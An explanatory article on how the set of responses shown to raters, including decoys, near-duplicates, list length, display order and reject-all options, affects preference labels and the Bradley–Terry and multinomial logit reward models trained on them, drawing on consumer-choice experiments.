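# How the Choice Set Shapes Preference Labels and the Reward Models Trained on Them

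## How a choice between responses becomes a reward score

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score for how good the response is. Developers need such models for tasks without an answer key, such as writing a story or giving advice. To build one, they collect preference labels. A rater reads two or more responses to the same prompt and picks the best. Raters may be paid workers, members of the public or AI judges (models that supply labels instead of people). Developers then adjust a chatbot so that its responses get higher scores. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

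Raters can pick only from the choice set, which is the responses shown together in one labelling task plus any extra options such as "tie" or "both are bad". The reward score is meant to describe a response by itself, regardless of what else was in the choice set. Whether it does depends on how raters produce the label and on the mathematical assumptions made about it.

### One label from start to finish

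Few developers publish both their human preference data and the method behind it. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert names NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets as the best exceptions. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a step-by-step account of the 2025 edition, which contains 40,476 comparisons.

Each comparison starts with a message that a real user sent to a chatbot. Two different language models, drawn from 17 that were popular in August 2024, each write a response. The candidate pool is the full set of responses from which those shown to a rater are drawn. Here it includes responses from a model with 2 billion parameters and one with 340 billion, so one response in a pair can be much better than the other.

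Three to five raters then judge the pair independently. Six of their seven options grade the preference, from −3 ("Response 1 is much better") to 3 (the same for Response 2), with no option for a tie. The seventh is "Neither response is valid". If five raters enter −2, −2, −1, 1 and 2, Wang and colleagues keep the three ratings that agree most (−2, −2 and −1), average them to −1.67 and round to −2, so Response 1 wins. The final label doesn't show that two of the five raters preferred Response 2.

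Wang and colleagues discard a comparison if its three closest ratings are more than two points apart or if any rater chose "Neither response is valid". They also exclude comparisons whose average rating rounds to zero from the reward model's training. Each remaining comparison provides a pairwise label, a record of which of two responses raters preferred.

The reward model is a language model, in this case Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, with an added layer that turns its internal representation at the end of a response into a single number. It scores one response at a time, without access to the other response in the pair. The preference labels have a large effect on what the finished chatbot does. When Wang and colleagues trained a chatbot using a reward model built from the English part of the data, its score on Arena Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult user prompts, rose from 62.4 to 87.0.

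### From picks to scores

The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, connects scores to picks. Write r(A) for the score of response A and r(B) for that of response B. Then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model predicts that raters prefer A 73% of the time. A gap of 2 points gives 88%, and equal scores give 50%. The prediction is a probability because raters disagree. The labelers for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, agreed with one another about 73% of the time, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

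Training uses the formula to infer scores from raters' choices. For each label, the training program computes the probability that the current scores give to the rater's pick, and the loss is minus the logarithm of that probability. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the loss is 0.31 when the rater picks A and 1.31 when the rater picks B. The program then raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's, making larger changes when the pick was less expected. If 73 raters in 100 preferred A to B and nothing else constrained the scores, the gap would settle at ln(73/27), or about 1. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same formula but trains the language model on the labels without a separate reward model.

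The predicted percentages can be close to raters' actual choice rates. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) compared the score gaps of Anthropic's early reward models with crowdworkers' choices on pairs held out from training. Models trained only on helpfulness labels followed the Bradley–Terry curve very well, and models trained on a mix of helpfulness and harmlessness labels were slightly under-confident. However, the test used new pairs of the same kind, so it doesn't show whether the scores would still predict raters' choices if they saw the same responses alongside different alternatives.

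For more than two responses, the usual extension is the multinomial logit model. The chance that a rater picks response i from a set is

P(i) = exp(r(i)) / (sum of exp(r(j)) over every response j in the set)

If responses A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by that sum gives predicted shares of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9%. With only two responses in the set, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. The loss is again the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of the response that was picked.

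### Why the zero point is arbitrary

Add 100 to every score in these examples and no prediction changes, since both formulas depend only on differences. Raters also compare only responses to the same prompt, so the constant could be 100 for one prompt and −5 for another without affecting the fit to any label. A reward model may give 3 to a poem and 1 to a piece of code. The labels provide no ground for concluding that the poem is the better piece of work, or that either is any good. (In practice one network scores all prompts, so its scores will not drift about at random, but whatever holds them together comes from the network and its training.)

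Developers therefore set the zero by convention. The InstructGPT team shifted the scores so that responses written by its labelers averaged 0. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019), an earlier OpenAI paper, rescaled scores so that the original language model's outputs had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Neither zero marks the line between acceptable and unacceptable responses. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) tries to put zero at that line by letting raters reject every response shown and fixing the score of that option at 0.

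The lack of a fixed zero point matters in best-of-N sampling, a common use of reward models. A system generates N responses to a prompt, scores them and returns the one with the highest score. The arbitrary constant doesn't affect the selection, because only the order of scores within the prompt counts. But if all N responses are poor, the system returns the least bad one, and nobody can reliably tell from its score that it is poor.

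Best-of-N sampling is easy to confuse with a best-of-n label, which records which of n responses a rater picked as best. A rater makes the label before the reward model exists, while the sampling requires a finished reward model. One dataset can involve both. For part of their data, Bai and colleagues showed crowdworkers responses that best-of-N sampling had already selected, most often with N at 16. The crowdworkers still saw two responses at a time and gave ordinary pairwise labels, but the responses were much stronger.

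### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

In the three-response example, A's share is 2.7 times B's. Removing C changes their shares to 73% and 27%, which keeps the ratio the same. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), and it means that adding an option doesn't change the odds between the existing ones. Formally, for any two responses x and y, P(x)/P(y) is the same in every choice set that contains both.

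Both formulas assume IIA because each score depends on one response alone. Adding a response adds a term to the denominator, which shrinks every existing share in the same proportion. In purely pairwise data, raters never see a third option added, so the assumption takes another form, which *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* calls the Luce product rule. It requires the odds of choosing A over C to equal the odds of choosing A over B multiplied by the odds of choosing B over C. If 73% of raters prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, then 88% must prefer A to C. A pairwise dataset can break this rule, in which case a Bradley–Terry reward model fits scores that only approximate the observed preference rates.

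Economists derive the multinomial logit differently. They assume that a person's momentary liking for each option is the sum of a fixed part and a random part, and that the person chooses the option with the highest total. If the random parts are independent draws from the extreme value distribution, a bell-like curve, the logit formula follows. Daniel McFadden proved in 1974 that the converse also holds, so the formula implies that distribution, as *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* (2009) recounts. IIA follows from the independence of the random parts. The manual for the statistics package Stata accordingly recommends judging IIA by considering whether the random parts might be correlated across options.

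Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, imagine a population split evenly between dog lovers and cat lovers, and three messages that guess a person's favourite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". If people see only "dog" and "cat", half pick each. When "feline" is added, a logit model that scores all three equally predicts that the share for "dog" will fall from a half to a third, only because "cat" now has a synonym. But dog lovers would still pick "dog", and cat lovers would split between the other two, giving 50%, 25% and 25%. Almost any chatbot response has near-duplicates like "cat" and "feline", and raters hardly care which one they get.

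It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Xu and colleagues themselves say that the flaw is not pronounced in the most common set-up, where a reward model learns from pairs. They worry about departures from that set-up, including sets of four responses, where they found that the learned scores can reverse the majority's preference. Rho and Lee, whose own model assumes IIA, call it a tolerable approximation for responses to a fixed prompt, but grant that correlated options would need a richer model. The dispute is partly about which of many possible screens the rater sees.

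### The screens that raters see

The two-response screen with a strength scale, as in HelpSteer3-Preference, goes back at least to Anthropic's early work. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare two responses, from the same model or different ones, on an eight-step scale with no option for a tie. They dropped the close calls, where the crowdworker had marked the weakest degree of preference, and counted the remaining comparisons equally.

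Other screens let the rater decline to pick a winner. In *TaP* (2025), a project that generates preference data automatically, human annotators checked the AI judges' labels on 300 prompts by choosing from three options: A wins, B wins or tie. The public website Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, added a fourth option in April 2023. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for A, for B, for a tie or for "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes the vote with a simple model. The visitor perceives a quality in each answer and accepts only answers whose quality reaches an acceptability threshold. If even the better answer falls short, the visitor presses "both are bad". That vote gives information about how good the answers are, which a tie does not, because two answers can tie whether both are excellent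 or both are terrible.

Best-of-n labels are also used today. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Community Alignment, a Meta dataset for which 3,603 people in five countries picked their favourite of four responses, yielding 233,319 comparisons. In the first turn of each conversation, a model wrote three of the responses together, under instructions meant to make them express different values, and the fourth was a default response from Meta's Llama. Ziegler and colleagues used sets of four in 2019 so that raters had to read each prompt only once, and they trained their reward model directly on the multinomial logit loss. Picking the best of four was hard even for the researchers, who agreed with one another about 60% of the time on two of their tasks, where guessing would give 25%.

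In 2022, InstructGPT's labelers ranked lists of four to nine responses. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each list gave between 6 and 36 pairwise labels for the Bradley–Terry loss. The reward model overfit when the team shuffled those pairs into the dataset as separate examples, so they processed all pairs from one prompt together and averaged their loss. The averaging also stops prompts with long lists from dominating, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. More recently, *CARE* (2025) collected preference pairs on cultural questions from native speakers of Chinese, Arabic and Japanese, who both ranked and rated responses.

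According to Lambert, almost everyone trains on pairs marked "chosen" and "rejected", however the preferences were collected. Converting a ranking into pairs relies on the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). A pair taken from a nine-response ranking enters the loss as though the rater had seen only those two responses, when seven others were also on the screen. If IIA held, the other seven would not affect the odds between the two.

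Both formulas represent the choice set only through the scores of its responses, but at least five features of the set could affect which response a rater picks. The quality of the candidate pool determines how strong a response's rivals are. Where or in what order a response appears may favour it over an equally good one. The number of responses changes how much a rater must read and compare. A decoy, which is clearly worse than one of two other responses but not clearly worse than the second, may change which of those two a rater picks. A reject-all option lets raters who dislike every response avoid picking a winner.

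## Consumer experiments on decoys, extremes and near-duplicates

Most evidence about decoys comes from students choosing on paper between imaginary products described by two attributes, such as price and a quality rating. Marketing researchers and psychologists have used choices like these to study three context effects, which are changes in the preference between two options caused by the other options present. In the similarity effect, a near-duplicate takes votes mainly from the option it resembles. In the attraction effect, a decoy adds votes to the option that clearly beats it. In the compromise effect, an option gains votes when it becomes the middle of the range. All three contradict the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), so the multinomial logit model can't reproduce them, whatever scores it gives the options.

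### Near-duplicates

The pet-guessing messages, where "feline" takes votes from "cat" but not from "dog", are an example of the similarity effect. In 1972 the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed a model of such choices, elimination by aspects. It treats each option as a set of features, or aspects, each with a value. The chooser picks an aspect at random, with more valuable aspects more likely to be picked, and drops every option that lacks it. This repeats until one option remains.

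*Heuristic Choice Models*, a set of lecture slides from Indiana University, compares three trips: Paris, Rome, and Paris plus one dollar. Paris and Rome each have attractions worth 1,000, so people split 50–50 between them. Everyone chooses Paris plus a dollar over Paris alone, because the dollar is the only difference. The dollar barely matters when the alternative is Rome, and Paris plus a dollar wins with probability 1,001/2,001, or 50.02%.

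If all three trips are on offer, the same procedure gives Rome 49.98%, Paris plus a dollar 50.02% and plain Paris 0%, so the extra Paris trip doesn't reduce Rome's share.

Tversky tested elimination by aspects on people who judged patterns of dots, chose between gambles and picked college applicants. According to Exploring Economics' *the quirks of human decisions*, the model gave the best predictions for the gambles and the applicants, which differ in several ways at once. A standard rational-choice model did better for the dot patterns, which differ only in number of dots. Chatbot responses differ in many ways, so in this respect they are closer to the applicants than to the dots.

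### Decoys and regularity

Near-duplicates break IIA but leave a weaker condition intact. Regularity means that adding an option never raises the probability of choosing an existing one. Formally, if every option in set A is also in the larger set B, then for any option x in A,

P(x chosen from A) ≥ P(x chosen from B)

The logit model and elimination by aspects both satisfy regularity. In 1977 the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce wrote that regularity was the only general property of choice probabilities that experiments had not yet refuted.

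Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, showed that decoys break it. They gave 153 business students choices between cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, photographic film and television sets. One beer cost $1.80 a six-pack and had a quality rating of 50 out of 100, while another cost $2.60 and had a rating of 70. The decoy cost $1.80 and had a rating of 40, so it was plainly worse than the cheap beer but not the expensive one, which cost more. The cheap beer is called the target, because the decoy should make people more likely to choose it, and the expensive beer is called the competitor.

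One car's share rose from 44% without a decoy to 66% with one. Across the six categories, the target did better with a decoy in 18 of 24 comparisons. The average gain was 9.2 percentage points, with a range from 2 points for lotteries to 16 for television sets. Only about 2% of choices went to the decoys themselves.

Any violation of regularity also violates IIA. The odds of choosing that car over its competitor were 44 to 56 (0.79) without the decoy. With the decoy, at most 34% of students can have chosen the competitor, so the odds rose to at least 66 to 34 (1.94).

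The effect was much weaker when the researchers compared each student's choices with and without decoys. Two weeks later, 93 of the students chose again with the decoys removed, and the targets' average share was 53%, against 56% with the decoys. Huber and colleagues think many students repeated their earlier answers.

They also considered why decoys work. A beer with a rating of 40 widens the range of quality among the options, which might make the 20-point gap between the two better beers look smaller. However, decoys that widened the range twice as much were no more effective. Another possibility is that people compare the options in pairs and count wins. The target beats the decoy but the competitor doesn't, and that extra win would decide a close choice between the two.

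Decoys matter for pairwise labels too, although a screen with two responses can't show a target, a competitor and a decoy together. Huber and colleagues point out that no single scale of scores can fit the choices. If the target always beats the decoy, the gap between their scores must be infinite, yet the competitor's score must be a finite distance from both.

Suppose raters split evenly between target and competitor, and between competitor and decoy, but 95% prefer the target to the decoy. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are 0.66 for the target, 0 for the competitor and −0.66 for the decoy. Those scores imply that 66% of raters prefer the target to the competitor, when only 50% do. So a decoy in the candidate pool can raise the target's learned score without changing any rater's choice between the target and the competitor.

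### Extremes and compromises

A third option can shift a choice even if it isn't a bad option. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, ran an experiment with 372 marketing students and several kinds of product. One part used five calculators, ranging from one with 8 functions and a 1% chance of needing repair within two years to one with 40 functions and a 9% chance. Each student chose from three adjacent calculators in this range. The calculator with 16 functions got 48% of the choices when it was in the middle of the three and 26% when it was at the end. Across five product categories, being in the middle raised an option's share of choices by an average of 17.5 percentage points. The gain was statistically significant in nine of 11 cases, one of them only at the looser 10% level.

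The calculator figures mix the effect of being in the middle with the effect of facing different rivals. Simonson's test with calculator batteries avoids this problem because students always chose between the same two batteries, one lasting 12 hours with a 2% risk of corrosion and one lasting 14 hours with a 4% risk. The page also described a third battery that was out of stock. When this was a 10-hour battery with no risk of corrosion, the 12-hour one was in the middle and 66% chose it. When it was a 16-hour battery with a 6% risk, only 40% did. Nobody could choose the third battery, so the 26-point difference must come from how it changed people's view of the other two.

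Simonson argues that people who are unsure what they want look for a choice they can defend. They can say that an option "is clearly better than that one" or that it "has a bit of both". To test this, he told about half the students that their choices would appear in a booklet under their names, that the class would evaluate those choices and that they might have to justify them. He promised the rest confidentiality. Moving the decoy from one side to the other shifted choices by 17 points more among students who expected scrutiny. The compromise effect hardly differed between the groups, which counts against a single explanation for both effects.

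Recent theory also separates the attraction effect from the compromise effect. Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik (2026), in *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes*, study a chooser who credits each option for its rank on every attribute and weights the attributes by how much attention they get. Adding a decoy can help the target because the target outranks the decoy on more attributes than the competitor does. But the rule can't produce a compromise effect. If three options rank first, second and third on one attribute and third, second and first on another, equal attention to both attributes gives all three the same average rank. With unequal attention, the middle option lands between the two extremes.

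### The dispute over robustness

The attraction effect has also been found outside shopping questionnaires. Simonson cites two studies in which students chose between gambles and played one of their choices for real money, and both found the effect. Other researchers have reported it in hummingbirds, honeybees and slime moulds.

The size of the attraction effect depends heavily on the materials. In *Antecedents of the Attraction Effect*, Mishra, Umesh and Stem (1993) explained much of the variation for beer, cars and television sets with seven variables, including how meaningful the information was, how much people knew about the product and how similar the decoy was to the target. Simonson mentions an experiment in which explaining the numbers more fully weakened the effect but did not remove it.

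In 2014, Frederick, Lee and Baskin, and separately Yang and Lynn, reported a series of failures to find the attraction effect, particularly when people saw pictures or experienced a quality for themselves instead of reading a number. Huber, Payne and Puto replied the same year that the effect needs certain conditions. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* (Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava, 2025) lists four circumstances that Huber, Payne and Puto said would suppress it: a strong prior preference between the two main options, difficulty in seeing that the decoy is worse, large differences in what people care about, and a strong liking or dislike for the decoy. This makes the claim harder to refute, since a null result can always be attributed to one of the four. But in 2021 Trendl and colleagues ran an experiment with films that met all the conditions for the effect, and found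 an effect of almost exactly zero. They concluded that it may be confined to stylized materials.

In *Not Just for Consumers*, Trueblood and colleagues (2013) found an attraction effect when people were asked to pick the largest of three rectangles arranged in a row. They defined the effect as people choosing an option more often when the decoy favours it than when the decoy favours its rival. This comparison leaves out the two-option set, so it can show a violation of IIA but not, by itself, of regularity. The effect reversed when Spektor and colleagues (2018) arranged rectangles in a triangle.

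Rath and colleagues think the rectangles were poor decoys. For example, the target might be 10 units wide and 5 high, the competitor 5 wide and 10 high, and the decoy 10 wide and 4 high. Someone comparing one side at a time sees that the decoy is wider than the competitor. Someone comparing areas sees 50, 50 and 40, so the decoy is worse than both the target and the competitor, and the target loses its advantage.

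The preprint of *The Attraction Effect in Perceptual Decision-Making* tested this with star shapes designed to make the competitor harder to compare with the decoy. In pairwise trials, students recognized that the target beat the decoy more often than they recognized that the competitor beat it, by 18 percentage points for stars and 8.5 for rectangles. When three shapes appeared in a triangle, the stars produced an attraction effect, while the rectangles produced neither an attraction effect nor its reverse.

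A related 2025 manuscript, *Pair-wise Comparison Difficulty Mediates the Attraction Effect*, suggests that layout matters because it determines which comparison is easiest. Students in one experiment found rectangles easier to compare side by side than on a diagonal. In another, among choices of either the target or the competitor, the target got 56% when it was level with the decoy and 44.5% when the competitor was. Its share across all layouts was 51%, which is indistinguishable from no effect, so an average effect near zero can result from two real effects that cancel out.

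The best reading of this dispute is that decoys shift choices when people can easily see that the decoy loses to one option but not that it loses to the other. This condition may also explain the result with films, as Rath and colleagues suggest, but their experiments used only shapes.

### What the effects predict for written answers

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. One answer gives a working method in two sentences. Another gives the same method in steps, explains why not to use hot water and covers dried stains. Half the raters prefer each. Now add a third answer that is as long as the second but repeats itself and omits dried stains. The table shows how the votes might split. The shares are invented, except that the attraction row uses the 9-point gain and 2% decoy share from Huber and colleagues.

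| Assumption | Short answer | Thorough answer | Worse thorough answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No third answer | 50% | 50% | – |
| IIA holds | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Similarity effect | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Attraction effect | 39% | 59% | 2% |

The similarity and attraction effects work against each other, and which is stronger depends largely on whether raters notice that the third answer is worse. If they don't, it splits the vote of people who like detail, but if they do, hardly anyone picks it and it can only make the thorough answer look better. Huber and colleagues used the same reasoning to explain why earlier experiments had found no violations of regularity: the added options were good enough to take votes, which hid any boost they gave to similar options.

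The compromise effect makes no clear prediction here, because the third answer isn't at an extreme. It would apply if the third answer were a good two-page answer that covered wool, silk and the chemistry of tannins. The thorough answer would then be the middle option and should be chosen more often relative to the short one.

A short answer could also benefit from appearing beside two long ones. *Perceptual Focus Effects in Choice* describes experiments in which adding options clearly worse than one existing option reduced that option's share, because the other existing option stood out visually. A single short answer could stand out in the same way. The researchers expected this effect to be weaker when people choose analytically, so careful raters may be less prone to it.

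Few researchers have tested these effects on people judging prose, search results or chatbot responses. The experiments described above used numbers, shapes or films. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) is a little closer to these tasks because it reports decoy effects in choices between job candidates, but AI models made those choices.

The attraction effect is probably weaker with prose. A beer with the same price and a lower rating is visibly worse, but a rater may have to read two long answers closely to notice that one omits a step. Huber and colleagues expected that a decoy's inferiority would be harder to recognise when the options had more attributes. Raters also usually judge overall quality, which is like judging the area of a rectangle. If they judge the padded answer worse than the short one too, it no longer works as a decoy. Many raters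 also have a settled preference for short or long answers, so a third answer is less likely to change their minds.

Some features of labelling work could preserve the effect. Huber and colleagues thought that stretching the range of an attribute might matter more in complex choices, because people can take in a range at a glance. Raters can likewise see an answer's length before reading it. Raters who expect a supervisor to check their picks are in much the same position as Simonson's students who expected to justify theirs. If a screen shows three or more answers, the most likely decoy is a slightly damaged copy next to the original, where the flaw is easiest to see.

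## Consumer experiments on long menus, order and the right to decline

Consumer researchers have also varied how many products people see, where each product is placed, whether people may leave without buying, and whether they judge products together or one at a time. Participants chose products such as jam, stockings and laptops, so any implication for people who rate chatbot responses is a prediction.

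### The number of options

Choice overload is the idea that a larger selection can make people less willing to choose, or less happy with what they choose. The best-known evidence comes from a study published in 2000, in which Iyengar and Lepper set up a tasting table with either 6 or 24 exotic jams in a Californian grocery store. Everyone who stopped got a coupon for $1 off a jar. The large display attracted 60% of passers-by and the small one 40%, but only 3% of those who stopped at the large display bought jam, compared with 30% at the small one.

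*On the advantages and disadvantages of choice* (Misuraca, Nixon and colleagues, 2024) describes another experiment by Iyengar and Lepper, in which students could choose from either six or 30 essay topics. Of the students offered six topics, 74% handed in an essay, compared with 60% of those offered 30. The students offered six topics also wrote better essays.

Later attempts to find the effect often failed, including a repeat of the jam study in a German supermarket. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) pooled 63 comparisons from 50 published and unpublished experiments, with 5,036 participants in total. On average, the larger selection made outcomes worse by 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.12. Results varied more than chance would explain, and people with expertise or clear prior preferences did better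 with more options.

An average near zero can hide real effects in both directions. Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, analysed 99 observations covering 7,202 people and identified four conditions that make overload more likely: a difficult task, a complex set of options, uncertain preferences and a wish to minimise effort. After accounting for these, they found a significant overall effect.

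How many of the four hold when raters compare long texts?

- **A difficult task** almost certainly does. Difficulty rises with the number of attributes on which options differ. In one experiment that Scheibehenne and colleagues included, offering 30 pencils instead of 6 reduced satisfaction by 0.81 standard deviations when the descriptions covered six attributes. With one attribute there was no such loss. Long responses differ in accuracy, coverage, tone, structure and much else.
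- **A complex set** depends on the candidate pool. One clearly superior response makes the choice easy. The choice is harder if all the responses are good, or if each has something the others lack, such as a worked example in one and a safety warning in another.
- **Uncertain preferences** depend on the prompt. A programmer may know exactly what a piece of code should do, while a rater reading advice on an unfamiliar disease may not know what to look for.
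- **A wish to minimise effort** is likely among raters whose pay depends on how many tasks they finish.

The small selections in these experiments averaged seven options and the large ones 34, whereas labelling screens usually show two to nine responses. Most of the experiments also measured whether people chose anything or how satisfied they were, but a rater who has to pick a winner will produce a label even if they feel overloaded.

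The prediction for response labelling is that raters will make more careless picks when a screen shows more long responses. The harm depends on how careless raters choose. In the earlier multinomial logit example, responses A, B and C had predicted shares of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9%. If a fifth of raters pick at random, the shares become 60%, 26% and 14%. The learned scores move closer together, but their order stays the same. If that fifth pick the longest response instead, and C is the longest, the shares become 53%, 20% and 27%, and C overtakes B.

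### Order and position

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers judged four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. According to *What We Don't Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People*, none of them mentioned position when explaining their choice.

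Being listed first on a ballot can gain a candidate votes. California orders candidates by a randomly drawn alphabet, which allowed Ho and Imai (2008) to measure the effect in elections from 1978 to 2002. Being listed first gained candidates about three percentage points in nonpartisan races but made no detectable difference to major-party candidates in general elections. Position therefore seems to matter most when people have little else to go on, as when shoppers compared identical stockings.

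The position people favour varies with the task. Bar-Hillel (2015), in *Position Effects in Choice From Simultaneous Displays*, notes that people choose dishes more often from the beginning or end of a menu, but bottles more often from the middle of a supermarket shelf. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* cites experiments in which people favoured the middle one of several pens or chairs.

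Order effects probably depend partly on when people stop looking. A voter can read down a list and stop at the first acceptable name, which helps whoever is at the top. Nisbett and Wilson suggested that their shoppers held off choosing the stockings they saw first because they were in the habit of looking around before committing. People who have to try everything before choosing may also remember the last option best. *In the real world people prefer their last whisky when tasting options* reports a preference for the last drink in a long tasting, and cites an experiment in which people who sampled five wines generally preferred the first or the last.

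In response labelling, raters who stop reading once they find a good response should therefore favour the one shown first, and raters who read everything before deciding may favour the one shown last. Either effect should be largest when the responses are similar in quality.

Randomising the order would remove most of the bias. Suppose response A deserves a score one point higher than B, and appearing first adds half a point. Raters then prefer A 82% of the time when it comes first and 62% when it comes second. With random order, the average is 72%, close to the 73% expected without a position effect. But if A always came first, the reward model would learn a gap of 1.5 points instead of 1. That could easily happen if a developer always showed the newer model's response on the left.

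### The right to decline

Shoppers can usually leave without buying, but many choice experiments require them to pick something. Dhar (1997), in *Consumer Preference for a No-Choice Option*, studied what happens when they can decline. In one experiment, 300 students looked at the same five products in each of four categories. They then imagined visiting a shop that stocked only one or two of the five, and chose either to pick a product or to look elsewhere. The table gives the percentage who chose to look elsewhere.

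| Product | One attractive option | Two equally attractive options | One attractive and one inferior option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordless phone | 36% | 48% | 21% |
| Headphones | 40% | 48–50% | 18% |
| Laptop | 32% | 46–48% | 12% |
| Camera | 34% | 45–46% | 22% |

Students were less likely to buy anything when a second attractive product was added, and more likely to buy when the added product was inferior. In a similar experiment with 190 students, adding an equally attractive product reduced purchases by 11 percentage points on average, while adding an inferior one raised them by 14.

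A multinomial logit model that treats declining as one more option with a fixed score can't reproduce this pattern. With one laptop on offer, the odds of buying were 68 to 32. In the model, adding a second, equally good laptop would double those odds and reduce the share who decline to 19%, but that share rose to almost half. This also violates regularity, because adding a laptop increased the share choosing an existing option, declining.

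Dhar argues that people decline when they can't tell which option is best, even if they like both. He asked 30 students to think aloud as they chose. Those who declined to choose between two equally attractive products voiced about as many thoughts in favour of one (2.6) as of the other (2.4). Those who made a choice voiced 2.6 thoughts in favour of the product they picked and 1.4 in favour of the other. In another experiment, students were 17 percentage points more likely to decline if they had first rated how each feature affected their preference. Rating every feature made the same products seem more evenly matched.

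Some raters will probably use a reject-all option when torn between two good responses. This should be more common on screens without a "tie" button, such as the one used for HelpSteer3-Preference, although the wording of that screen's reject-all option, "Neither response is valid", may discourage it. A reward model trained to treat every rejection as a sign of poor quality would then underrate good responses that were paired with similarly good ones. Raters will probably also declare more ties, or reject more pairs, if they have to grade each response on accuracy, clarity and tone before choosing.

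Both effects may be weaker among raters than in Dhar's experiments. His students could hope to find something better in another shop, but a rater who rejects two responses doesn't get a better one.

The right to decline also changes which option wins. In *The Effect of Forced Choice on Choice* (2003), Dhar and Simonson compared choices people had to make with choices they could decline. When people could decline, options that were average on every attribute lost a disproportionate share, and so did options in the middle of a range, which weakened the compromise effect. These options are safe picks for undecided people, who are the most likely to decline if they can.

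Letting people decline to choose strengthened the attraction effect, however. This is probably because an option that plainly beats a decoy gives people a reason to choose it, so fewer of them decline.

If raters behave similarly, forcing them to pick a response will favour responses that are adequate in every respect over those with a major strength and a major weakness. Letting raters reject every response would reduce that advantage. On screens with three or more responses, it would also make intermediate responses less popular and decoys more influential.

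### The "none" question in market research

Companies often use surveys to estimate demand for products that don't exist yet. Each question describes several versions of a product with different features and prices, and asks which one the respondent would buy. Researchers usually add "none of these", because otherwise the survey would record a sale for every question. They can then fit a multinomial logit model in which "none" has its own score. People would choose a product that scores above "none" over buying nothing if it were the only one on offer. Ordinary preference labels have no such reference point, but Rho and Lee's proposal to fix the score of a reject-all option at zero would supply one.

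But a respondent who picks "none" doesn't reveal which product they disliked least. Market researchers therefore developed a two-step version, called dual response, which Brazell and colleagues discussed in a 2006 paper. Respondents first pick the best product, without the option of "none", and then say whether they would really buy it. If 100 people respond and 40 of them would buy nothing, the one-step version yields 60 product picks, while the two-step version yields 100, plus 100 answers about whether people would buy the product they picked.

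A labelling screen could likewise ask which response is better and then whether that response is acceptable. The predicted benefit is greatest when the candidate responses are weak, because a one-step reject-all option would then lose the most comparisons. The second answer should also be a cleaner measure of quality, since raters have already chosen the response they prefer. But the first step is still a forced choice, so safe, average responses should keep their advantage.

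The order of the two questions may also matter. In an experiment by Gao and Simonson that Scheibehenne and colleagues included, people chose from 10 or 50 kinds of jelly bean. When they decided whether to buy before choosing a kind, the larger selection made them more likely to buy, by 0.67 standard deviations. When they chose a kind first, the larger selection made them slightly less likely to buy, by 0.22 standard deviations, though this result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Each version had only 43 participants. Still, the experiment suggests that raters might accept more responses from a large set if they were asked about acceptability first.

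### Options seen together or alone

A rater usually compares responses side by side, while someone using a chatbot usually sees one response at a time. Psychologists call these joint evaluation and separate evaluation, and people's preferences can reverse between them.

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked students how much they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw only one dictionary offered an average of $24 for the smaller one and $20 for the larger. Students who saw both offered $19 for the smaller and $27 for the larger.

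In another of his experiments, students made salary offers to two applicants for a programming job. One had excellent grades but had written only 10 programs in the required language, and the other had mediocre grades but had written 70. Students who saw only one applicant offered $32,700 a year to the one with better grades and $26,800 to the one with more experience. Students who saw both offered $31,200 and $33,200, respectively. In each experiment, the gap between the two options was not statistically significant by the usual standard in one of the two conditions, but the change in the gap between separate and joint evaluation was highly significant.

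Hsee explains the reversals by how easily people can judge each attribute without a comparison. Most students know that a torn cover is bad and that high grades are good, but few know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, so they largely ignore that number until they see a dictionary with 20,000. People give the harder attribute more weight when a comparison helps them judge it.

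The same applies to many qualities of a chatbot response. Spelling mistakes and a rude tone are obvious without a comparison, but omissions are much harder to spot. Advice on removing wine stains may seem complete until a rater sees another response that also covers dried stains. Side-by-side labels should therefore give more weight to thoroughness than users would when reading a single response.

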